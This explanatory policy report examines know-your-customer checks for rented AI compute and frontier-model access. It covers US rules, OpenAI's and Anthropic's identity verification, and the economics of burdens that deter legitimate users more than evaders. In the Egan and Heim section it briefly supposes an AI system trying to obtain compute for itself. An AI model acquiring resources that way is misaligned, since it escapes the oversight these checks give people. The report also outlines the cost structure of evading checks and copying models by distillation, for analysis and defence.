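# Know-your-customer rules for computing power and AI models: the burden on legitimate users and evasion by others

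## What customer checks are, and the two ways they fail

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a procedure a provider uses to establish a customer's identity and assess the risk of serving them. Banks run one on people who open accounts. Since about 2023, governments, researchers and technology companies have been extending the practice to customers who want to rent large amounts of computing power or use frontier models, the most capable AI models available at the time. A check can fail by admitting someone the rule exists to keep out or by turning away a legitimate customer.

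### How people reach powerful AI

Developers need processing power, which the field calls compute, to train and run AI models, and they get it mostly from specialised AI chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, put the growth in training compute since 2010 at a factor of 55 million. Most developers cannot sensibly build data centres on the scale now needed, so they rent compute over the internet from cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and pay by the hour for each chip. US rules call this service "infrastructure as a service", or IaaS.

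Once a chip has left the country, nobody can recall it or decide what it computes, but a cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment. Egan and Heim base much of their case for customer checks on this difference and on a gap in the law at the time. US export controls of October 2022 restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese organisations could still use the same chips remotely through a cloud account, and no US rule required the provider to verify who was renting.

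Most people use a model that a company has already trained, usually through an app or a website, and never rent chips themselves. Businesses and programmers tend to use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Through an API, a firm's software can automatically send a model thousands of questions and collect the answers. The firm may then build a product on the model and sell it to people who have no direct contact with the model's owner.

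An API provider can trace each request to a customer's account, but may know very little about the person who holds that account. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on models in use, distinguishes this kind of account identity from full KYC.

BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, describes two kinds of customer check, one by cloud providers on the developers who rent from them and one by AI companies on the people who use their models. The two checks catch different people. A criminal who wants a chatbot's help with a break-in won't be among a cloud provider's largest customers, and a laboratory that trains its own model on rented chips doesn't need a chatbot account.

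### What the checks should prevent

The oldest worry is about foreign armed forces and organisations under sanctions. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, and Egan and Heim propose extending that requirement to compute above a set threshold. A cloud provider can apply the list only if it knows who its customers are.

For finished models, the concern is more often cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but they also need to know who is asking and why, because a filter on the text alone can't distinguish identical requests made for different purposes. In BlueDot's example, a genuine security firm may use AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so that the bank can repair them, while an unknown group in North Korea may ask for exactly the same thing in order to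 rob it.

Models can also be copied through distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and nobody objects. The dispute is over competitors who covertly distill someone else's. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of this by name. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. Anthropic also loses business to cheap copies, so it has a commercial interest in making this argument, though the argument may still be right. By October, the company had reported early evidence, in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation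 attacks* (2026), that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

Customer checks at cloud providers cannot catch some dangers. Egan and Heim concede that certain specialised models already raise fears about biological and chemical weapons without needing much compute. A scheme that monitored only the largest customers would miss these models, and they think one that monitored everybody would collect too much information to be useful and burden the whole industry.

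### Three questions from banking

In any setting, a provider running a check tries to establish who the customer is, who owns or controls them, and what they want the service for.

*Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* sets out the checks required of banks by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that polices money laundering. A bank must verify its customers' identities, identify and verify the real owners of companies that open accounts, understand the "nature and purpose" of the relationship, and continue monitoring afterwards.

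To check a customer's identity, a bank collects a name, a date of birth, an address and a government identification number, and checks them against a document or another source. But many customers are companies, and a company can have owners who appear nowhere in its dealings with the bank. The person who really owns or controls a company, regardless of who is named on paper, is its beneficial owner. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) describe the fixed test US banks use. Banks must identify everyone who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, plus one person who runs it, which gives between one and five names.

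The third question is what the customer will do with the goods or service, known as the end use. The end user is whoever will actually use it, and may not be the buyer. A bank asks about end use so that it can learn what activity is normal for the customer and notice when payments no longer fit.

Egan and Heim apply all three questions to compute almost unchanged. Their draft list for cloud providers includes proof of incorporation, the names of directors, the beneficial owners with their nationalities and home addresses, and a general account of what the compute is for, including details of anyone to whom the customer will sublet it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes KYC for compute in much the same terms. The third question fits compute worst, because a cloud provider cannot follow a customer's activity the way a bank can follow money. The provider knows how many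 chips a customer uses and for how long, but often cannot see what they are computing, and some providers sell "confidential compute" designed to make it technically impossible for them to look.

Customer checks in banking took decades to become settled practice. The US legal duties date from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which, as the law firm KJK notes, later laws such as the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 amended. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports from banks rose sharply. Evasion rose too. Banks had to report cash dealings above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began splitting theirs into smaller sums.

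The public also disliked the idea. When US regulators proposed formal "Know Your Customer" rules for banks in the late 1990s, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the agencies involved, received 254,394 comments, and an overwhelming majority were strongly opposed. Small banks complained about the cost and individuals about the loss of privacy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (2001).

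In 1999, a committee of bank supervisors from several countries surveyed cross-border banking and found that customer checks had many gaps in some places and were absent in others. In response, the Basel Committee's *Customer due diligence for banks* (2001) recommended tiered checks, with closer scrutiny for riskier accounts. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989, sets the standard that countries write into their own laws.

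Rule-makers have recently relaxed some requirements. A February 2025 amendment to the current standard, FATF (2012), requires countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low. Since February 2026, FinCEN has let US banks stop identifying a company's owners again each time the company opens another account. The cost of compliance helps explain the demand for such changes. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of $40.7 billion for US financial institutions in 2022, but it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and may benefit from a high estimate.

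### What a check costs an honest customer

That figure counts only what institutions spend. The checks also take customers' time and cause them trouble, and the best vocabulary for describing this comes from research on welfare programmes. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) adopts an existing definition of administrative burden, a person's experience of a policy's implementation as onerous, and divides the burden into three kinds of cost. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) still uses the same three.

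Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a service exists, whether one qualifies and what one has to do. About a quarter of the people who qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax credit for low-paid workers, never receive it. *Administrative burdens in the time of Covid-19* (Herd and Moynihan, 2020) points to research suggesting that many of them have not heard of it.

Compliance costs come from doing what the rules require, such as filling in forms, finding documents and travelling to an office. To claim that same credit, workers must file a tax return even if they owe no tax, and one study found that about 57% of claimants used a tax preparer.

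Psychological costs are the stigma, stress and loss of control that a procedure can bring. In one survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not get them, 27% said they would not apply. Nearly half of that group gave reasons related to stigma, such as not wanting others to realise they were poor.

An administrative burden can be justified if it is in proportion to what the requirement achieves. Moynihan and colleagues distinguish administrative burden from "red tape", which in the research literature means rules with no legitimate purpose. Administrative burdens often have a legitimate purpose. For example, a programme for the poor has to find out who is poor.

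The researchers had citizens and governments in mind, and unlike a welfare claimant, a customer who dislikes one AI company's procedure can sometimes go to a rival. Still, customers face the same burdens. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a procedure the company uses for certain capabilities and in certain safety checks. The user needs a physical, government-issued photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and typically finishes in under five minutes. That is little trouble for someone with a passport at hand. But Anthropic does not accept digital driving licences or temporary paper IDs, so a person who has just lost their wallet and holds a paper replacement must wait for the new card. Average completion times don't reflect that wait. Others will have the right document but be reluctant to give it, together with an image of their face, to a company they know only as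 a website.

### Wrongly admitted, wrongly refused

A customer check wrongly admits someone when it lets in an evader, a person the rule is meant to keep out who tries to get access anyway. If a legitimate user fails the check or gives up before finishing it, the check has wrongly refused them. Giving up counts as a wrong refusal because the user qualified but still goes without access.

The number of people each error affects depends heavily on how rare evaders are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are evaders. The check stops 80 of the evaders and mistakenly stops only 2% of everyone else. That 2% is 1,998 people, so about 96% of the 2,078 people refused are legitimate applicants, and 20 evaders get through.

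In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said Anthropic had suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the New Zealand subscriber's suspension looks like a wrongful refusal, but it may not be one if Anthropic acted on something else in the account. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied.

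Wrongful admissions at least tend to come to light, because what evaders do after they get in leaves logs. Anthropic, for example, relied partly on data attached to the requests to identify who was behind the copying campaigns it described in February 2026. A careful evader may never be found, but investigators have logs to examine, and governments and the press have reason to ask about evasion.

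Wrongful refusals are mostly invisible in providers' records. A legitimate user who fails the check is recorded as a blocked account, just as an evader would be. When someone abandons the process partway, the provider cannot know whether an evader gave up or a student could not find a passport. Someone who reads the list of requirements and closes the page leaves no record.

Welfare agencies have the same blind spot, partly because of the law. Herd and Moynihan point out that US states must report to the federal government how much they pay to ineligible people, but need not systematically report how many eligible people go without. For food stamps, the overpayment rate was 5 to 6%, while about 20% of eligible people received nothing. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the first counts money and the second counts people, some of whom may not have wanted the help. Even so, the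 error that states had to measure looks like the smaller one. Researchers learned why people stayed away from food stamps only by finding likely claimants who were not in the programme and asking them. A cloud provider or AI company would have to do something similar to count its own missing customers.

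## What cloud customers and AI users must now prove

The United States has no know-your-customer rule for cloud providers as broad as its rules for banks. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024 and appears never to have finished it. A narrower rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires chip suppliers and data centres to find out whether large customers belong to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. AI companies mostly set their own rules for checking the customers who use their models, and usually require the checks for access to particular features.

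### The scheme Egan and Heim proposed

The plan that Egan and Heim published in 2023 is a good baseline because it covers more than anything the US government has since adopted for cloud customers. It would check only customers whose chips perform more than a set total number of operations. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations using the chip's speed, so they would not have to look at the customer's work.

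The government would have to revise the threshold regularly. Otherwise, as training methods improve, developers could reach the same level of ability with fewer operations and fall below the threshold. Providers would also have to cooperate, since none of them can see what a customer rents elsewhere. Sharing customer information with competitors could create antitrust problems, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what providers may share.

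Above the threshold, providers would collect information on the customer, look for signs of fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a "high-risk" profile. The government would write those profiles, so cloud companies wouldn't have to decide for themselves who is dangerous. Egan and Heim want the Commerce Department to hire staff to design the scheme with industry and enforce it. They also want other countries to adopt similar rules, partly so that American providers don't lose customers to foreign ones that check customers less carefully.

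The plan covers the development of models but not the compute that companies use to run them afterwards. It leaves open whether a company that trains models on its own machines should keep the same records. In a footnote, Egan and Heim say providers should confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI system trying to obtain compute for itself would fail the check.

They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, which a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023. They argued that American cloud companies would lose market share under a ban while China built up its own capability or found access elsewhere, and that a handful of rented chips gives China no strategic advantage. They preferred to watch the largest users and restrict those who posed a risk.

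### The 2024 proposal for cloud accounts

The Commerce Department's proposal grew out of a worry about foreign hackers, who rented American servers to steal data or spy and moved to new ones before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers, which buy access and sell it on and might keep no record of their customers. In January 2021 an executive order told the department to propose identity checks. A second order, in October 2023, extended the effort to the training of large AI models.

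The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, put both orders into one draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). American cloud providers would have needed a written procedure, called a customer identification program, for verifying the identity of foreign customers. At a minimum, they would have had to collect a name, an address, the means and source of payment, an email address, a telephone number and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks.

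Separately, a provider would have had to report to the department if it knew a foreign customer was going to train a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. The draft left the technical definition of such a model to the Commerce Secretary, who could update it. The Secretary could also have barred or restricted accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in a whole country, if an investigation found a pattern of abuse.

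On paper, these duties concerned only foreigners. But a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without questioning all of them, so Americans would have borne some of the burden too.

The bureau had already consulted the public in 2021 and received 21 comments. Commenters said providers collected no uniform set of data from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a payment method. Most commenters expected substantial costs. Some warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers, and others thought the effort would fail because malicious hackers know how to get around identity verification.

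That last objection is weaker than it seems. The bureau was partly concerned with how quickly attackers can replace one rented server with another, and a check that takes a skilled attacker a few days to pass may still be useful if getting a new server used to take minutes. But the commenters had a point about the burden, since every honest foreign customer would have to go through the check, and determined hackers would treat it as routine.

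The bureau accepted that at least some providers would face compliance costs. To ease them, it allowed providers to fit their programs to their size, complexity and level of risk. A provider that followed good security practices against abuse could also apply for an exemption for itself, a type of account or a reseller. Some commenters had opposed any exemptions, arguing that they would defeat the purpose.

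President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require the training reports. The 2021 order, from the end of his first term, remained in force. The department appears not to have finalized the draft rule.

### Chip designers must show that a chip is harmless

A company can also get powerful chips by designing them and paying a factory, called a foundry, to make them. In January 2025, BIS added checks at this stage with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

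Under the rule, when a designer orders an advanced logic chip, the foundry must assume that it is a restricted chip for data centres, unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status or the order meets one of a few other conditions. The designer therefore carries the burden of proof. The companies that package finished chips must make the same assumption.

The rule is still in force, and the bureau tightened it in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that designers without approved or authorised status now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The change affects designers in every country subject to a licence requirement for advanced AI chips, a group that now includes Singapore and Brazil. A Singaporean start-up with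 no link to China therefore has fewer ways to clear its chip than it had in October.

The government may not strictly enforce these requirements. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives has called on it to enforce a Biden-era control meant to make chipmakers check their customers. The description fits the 2025 rule.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

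Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. The gap came from the bureau's own advice. BIS said in 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to close the gap by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls their export. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

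In November the department acted under its existing powers with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The licence requirement attaches to the chips, so suppliers need permission to rent them to certain customers, but the department did not declare a rental to be an export. Wiley's lawyers think this narrows the old position considerably without overturning it.

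A supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant" amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

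The test is about companies. The Berlin subsidiary of a Chinese group falls under it, while a German company with Chinese engineers does not.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips, so a university group that rents eight is far below it.

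This threshold measures capacity at one moment, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count operations over time. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP comes to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running continuously at full speed, those chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the October 2023 order required developers to report a training run. So the new rule applies to customers far smaller than the largest model developers. That makes some sense, because the rule is meant to cover running advanced models as well as training them.

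The count covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as one system. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

Providers need no licence to supply computing power for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products in online shops or posts on social media, because BIS does not see the same threat in them. To rely on this exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is computing.

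#### What a data centre has to find out

The bureau requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or the D:5 countries. The provider must trace the chain of companies up to the ultimate parent and establish where that parent has its headquarters, whereas a bank looks for the individuals who own at least 25% of a company.

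A supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but US export rules define that word broadly. It includes awareness of a high probability of that use, and the government can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoided the facts. A data centre that rents out a thousand chips without asking who owns the customer therefore has a poor defence.

The duty continues after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Norway buys chips to serve local firms and a year later wants to take on a large Chinese-owned customer. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the data centre's owner or operator, needs a licence, even if they had no role in the original purchase. The rule also removes an exemption from US export rules that foreign companies can often use when American parts make up only a small share of a product.

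Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call some of the bureau's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Operators can reply by citing the advice of 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power fell outside the rules.

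BIS will decide licence applications case by case, which is gentler, at least on paper, than its policy on shipping chips. A January licensing rule (Federal Register, 2026) set a presumption of denial for exports to companies with headquarters or a parent in the same group of countries, even when the company's office is elsewhere. A Chinese-owned firm in Europe therefore seems to have a better chance of renting a large cluster than of buying one. Egan and Heim would probably approve, since a provider can cut off a rented chip. But BIS gives a different reason for its remote-access rule, saying it wants to treat such access more like physical shipments.

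#### Five more countries

Under the second part of the rule, no matter who rents the chips, exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers there will pass them on. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports on them. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

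This part may burden legitimate buyers more than the first. A Brazilian research institute that wants its own advanced chips needs its supplier to get a licence, even if the institute has never dealt with anyone in China. An American company's data centre in the same city is exempt from this requirement. The institute can still rent computing power from a cloud provider without a licence.

The rule is interim and may change, and the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. Companies with questions about its meaning are also in an odd position because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. (A presidential order now prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI.) A fellow at the Council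 on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their users

AI companies set their own terms for identity checks and usually check an individual person. OpenAI introduced organisation verification for users of its API in April 2025. At launch, a representative of the organisation had to present a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers the API. Verified organisations got access to OpenAI's most advanced models and some extra features.

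OpenAI allowed each ID to verify only one organisation every 90 days. The limit makes it harder for one person to open many verified accounts, but it also restricts freelance programmers who set up systems for several small clients. The company also said that some organisations would not be eligible.

Anthropic asks users to verify their identity for certain capabilities, which it does not list, and may also ask during routine platform checks. A new customer therefore can't easily know in advance whether they will be asked.

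Anthropic accepts passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries if they are undamaged and in date. It refuses photocopies, scans and screenshots, as well as student cards, employee badges and bank cards. Somebody acting for an organisation must supply its legal name, address and business registration number, along with their own photo ID.

Another company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can look at the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, and promises not to copy the images or train its models on them. That may reassure some wary users, although they must now trust two companies.

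A user can fail verification for harmless reasons, such as a blurry photo, an expired card or a mistyped registration number. Anthropic allows several attempts and expects a better photo or a different ID to solve most failures. After that, the user can contact the company through a help form. If Anthropic closes an account after verification, the user must instead appeal to its Safeguards team. Anthropic's help page gives no failure rate and no deadline for an answer, so a business that depends on the account can't tell how long an error might lock it out.

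#### Extra proof for security work

For security work, companies have begun to use step-up checks, which apply stricter checks only to customers who want something riskier. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber for people who look for weaknesses in software to fix them. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. Researchers who wanted the most permissive models had to ask for an invitation.

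In September 2026 OpenAI began requiring users in the programme to log in with a hardware key, a small physical device they must have at hand. An ID check alone doesn't establish whether the person now using an account is the person who passed the check. The key keeps out a thief who has only the password, but it doesn't stop a verified user from lending out both the account and the key.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. When it announced the model in April 2026, it chose the users itself, mainly large technology and security companies and organisations that maintain important software. Passing Anthropic's identity check does not qualify anyone to use the model, so even a skilled independent researcher with a valid passport, a clean record and a good reason to use it would have no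 procedure for getting access.

| Check | Who must answer | What they must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce proposal, 2024 (not in force) | Foreign customers of US cloud providers, including through resellers | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone number, internet addresses | A cloud account |
| Foundry Due Diligence Rule, 2025 | Chip designers | Approved or authorised status, or that the chip meets another condition | Manufacture without the presumption that the chip is restricted |
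| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Companies that rent large amounts of compute | Where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Compute above 12 million TPP without a licence |
| OpenAI organisation verification | Organisations that use the API | One person's government ID | The most advanced models and some features |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber | Security professionals and their employers | Identity; a hardware-key requirement since September 2026 | Models for security work with fewer restrictions |
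| Anthropic, individuals | Users who receive a verification request | Physical photo ID, sometimes a live selfie | Certain capabilities, or passage through a platform check |
| Anthropic, organisations | Somebody acting for the organisation | Legal name, address, registration number and that person's photo ID | The same |

The compute rule depends on who owns the customer, not on which employee logs in, while the companies' checks focus more on the employee than on the owners. Since September 2025, Anthropic's terms have barred companies more than half owned from unsupported regions such as China, yet its verification page asks organisations for a registration number and doesn't mention owners. Anthropic can use the number to look a company up in a public register, but in many countries the register lists directors and not owners.

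## Why a requirement stops some people and not others

A customer check makes the same demand of everyone it covers, but one person may meet it in five minutes while another needs several weeks. Economists have studied such differences since at least the early 1970s, mostly in welfare programmes. In their theory, a burden can help if it deters the people a programme should exclude more than the people it should serve. Customer checks can easily do the opposite, deterring legitimate users more than the people they are meant to stop.

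### How a burden can sort people

Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, imagine a government that wants to give money to the needy but cannot observe need directly. It can see earnings, for example, so a person who could earn well may work less and claim the money. They call such a person an impostor.

In their example, one worker earns twice as much per hour as the other. The government can transfer at most 1.25 units of income to the low-paid worker before the better-paid one is tempted to pose as poor. If it also bars recipients from earning more than 3.6 units, which is less than the low-paid worker would choose to earn, posing as poor means giving up much more income. The government can then raise the payment to 1.575. The low-paid worker dislikes the limit but is better off overall, and the sum of the two workers' wellbeing rises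 slightly, from 7.237 to 7.248.

A requirement can help even if it is pure waste, such as a tedious procedure, because it can discourage applicants who would gain little. Nichols and Zeckhauser call such a requirement an ordeal. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10. If the ordeal takes 11 units from each, the first still gains 89 by applying, but the second would lose 1 and so has a reason not to apply. The burden is the same for both, so the sorting comes entirely from the difference in what they stand to gain. An ordeal sorts better if it is also more burdensome for those who gain less.

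Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than intended recipients. They also accept that any workable restrictions will miss some impostors and deny some people who should qualify.

An ordeal always destroys some value, and only better sorting can make up for that. In *Screening Frontiers*, Yang (2026) restates the theory for a government that can also use taxes, and finds two cases where an ordeal cannot help. The first is when people with higher ability, who need the transfer less, find the ordeal easier. The second is when they find it harder, but the ordeal makes take-up respond less to a small tax cut.

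### A test in 400 Indonesian villages

A large field experiment supports the hopeful version of the theory, in which a requirement can deter the people it is meant to deter. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) found that when applying for an Indonesian cash programme was made slightly more burdensome, the money went to substantially poorer people, as the government intended.

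The programme paid an average of about $130 a year for six years to very poor households with children or a pregnant woman. Officials could not observe how much a household spent, so they predicted it from about 30 visible facts, such as the material of the roof and whether anyone owned a motorbike. The prediction was rough, so even the poorest households rarely had more than a 40% chance of passing, and some households well above the limit had a 5 to 10% chance.

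The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, the statistics office followed its usual procedure of listing households that seemed poor, visiting them and enrolling those that passed the test. In the other, households had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the test there. Officials then repeated the test at the homes of most households that passed, and about a third of those retested failed. Applying cost the average household about $1.70 in time and money.

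Poorer households were much more likely to apply. About 61% applied at the 5th percentile of spending, 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. In the application villages, 16% of the very poorest households received the money, compared with 7% under the usual procedure. In the richer half of the population, where nobody should have received it, 1% did in the application villages and 2.5% did under the usual procedure.

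Recipients in the application villages spent 21% less per person than recipients elsewhere. When Alatas and colleagues allowed for differences between areas, the gap shrank to 11% and was no longer statistically significant, but it was 18 to 19% in a later survey with many more recipients. The programme was meant for the poorest households, but about 84% of those in the application villages received nothing, and about four in ten had never applied.

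The researchers also tested a heavier burden by placing some registration sites about 1.6 km farther away than others. The longer trip cut the share of households that applied by about six percentage points, but the researchers could not detect any change in the mix of rich and poor applicants. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement, though it did rule out one as large as the gain from requiring an application at all.

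To find out why $1.70 had such a large effect, the researchers built a model in which each household weighs the cost of applying against its chance of passing multiplied by the value of the money. A household with median spending had only a 3.6% chance of passing. When the researchers simulated every household expecting the same chance, almost all the sorting between poorer and better-off households disappeared. The small cost deterred better-off families because they expected to fail the test that followed.

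It also helped that many people did not know exactly how the test worked. Staff explained the programme at village meetings and gave example questions, but did not reveal the formula. According to the model, about half of the households still understood which facts counted. If all households had, the average recipient would have spent about 5% more, because better-off families that looked poor on paper would have known to apply.

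This makes it risky to apply the result to customer checks. The better-off Indonesian families stayed at home because they expected to fail, whereas an organised evader expects to pass after studying a provider's requirements or paying somebody who has.

### When the burden favours the evader

Two inequalities show how the sorting can reverse. A legitimate user goes on with a check if

**v ≥ c**

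Here v is what access is worth to that user, and c is the total of the learning, compliance and psychological costs of passing the check.

An organised evader goes on if

**W ≥ F/n + m**

W is what the evader expects to gain from each account. F is a fixed cost, incurred once, for example to learn how the check works or set up a company. Spread over n accounts, it comes to F/n per account. m is the cost of each further account.

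Suppose, with invented numbers, that F is $9,000, m is $5 and W is $50. A person who wants one account has to spend $9,005 to gain $50, so they give up. Someone who opens 1,000 accounts spends $9 + $5 = $14 per account and makes a profit of $36 on each.

The evader breaks even at n = F/(W − m) accounts, which is 200 in this example. Doubling the fixed cost to $18,000 raises the break-even point to 400 accounts, which may inconvenience someone planning thousands but won't stop them. But if the cost per account, m, rises to $50, the evader loses money at any scale. A high fixed cost therefore mainly deters small evaders, while a high cost per account also deters large ones.

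A casual evader wants just one account (n = 1), and a legitimate user usually does too, so that one account has to justify all the trouble of getting it. The burden per account is lightest for the people it is most important to stop, which is the reverse of what Nichols and Zeckhauser required.

An evader can also succeed with very few accounts if W is large enough. A company that wants thousands of advanced chips for several months may need only one cloud account, and that account may be worth so much that even a large F hardly matters.

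#### What an extra account costs

In security research, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* similarly separates attacks that cost almost the same however many people they reach from attacks that need effort for each victim. The first kind reaches orders of magnitude more people.

The prices of fake accounts give some idea of m for the simplest sort of check, a code sent to a phone by text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) describes an index of what sellers charge to get an account past that check on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Australia and Japan to the price of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID.

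Sellers can spread the fixed cost of one SIM card over hundreds of platforms, recovering it on the popular ones and profiting from the rest. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, only 21% of attempts worked with one large seller, compared with more than 90% with another. If buyers have to pay for failed attempts, a 21% success rate means each working account costs almost five times the price of one attempt.

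A check with a photo ID and a live selfie should cost much more to defeat than a text-message check, so these prices are not a good estimate of the cost of a verified account with an AI company. They do show that m depends partly on policy, since an extra account cost about 60 times as much in Japan as in Russia.

#### The failed plan to charge for email

Computer scientists faced the same problem with spam. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each email. Ordinary people would hardly notice a few seconds of computing, but a spammer sending millions of messages would not have enough machines. This looks like an ideal ordeal because the total burden grows with the number of messages.

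Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, estimated that an ordinary computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, leaving aside mailing lists. To make most spam unprofitable, they calculated, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to about 2,000 emails a day. But spammers would buy fast machines, so an honest sender's slower one might manage only about 500. Many spammers also used computers they had broken into, which cost them very little. To hold spam to 1% of legitimate email in that case, the limit would have to be about 250 a day.

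Laurie and Clayton then looked at the email sent by about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Depending on the limit, between 0.62% and 1.56% sent more in a day than the puzzle would allow. Measured by the hour, the share inconvenienced would be between 5% and 13%, because many people switch on their computers shortly before sending all their email. Spammers advertising very profitable goods could still afford to pay.

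The typical sender was well under the limit, but honest users varied a great deal, and some looked like spammers. Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between what honest senders and spammers could do, but they found a factor of only four or eight.

#### When anyone can produce the evidence

Generative AI may weaken requirements that rely on written evidence. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who sees applicants' credentials and work history and also asks for material such as cover letters. Applicants can use this material to appear better than they are, and some can do so more easily than others for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job.

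As these differences grow, the employer learns less and less from the material. When applicants' effort counts against a policy, the best policy gets closer and closer to choosing on credentials and work history alone. The proof covers every possible screening rule in the model, including very complicated ones.

An employer that cares only about whom it hires has no reason to drop the requirement, though, because the burden falls on the applicants. In the worst case, their effort can cancel out almost all the benefit of getting the job. A cloud provider or AI company that asks customers to describe their plans in writing is in a similar position, since reading the descriptions may take it little effort, while each customer has to prepare one.

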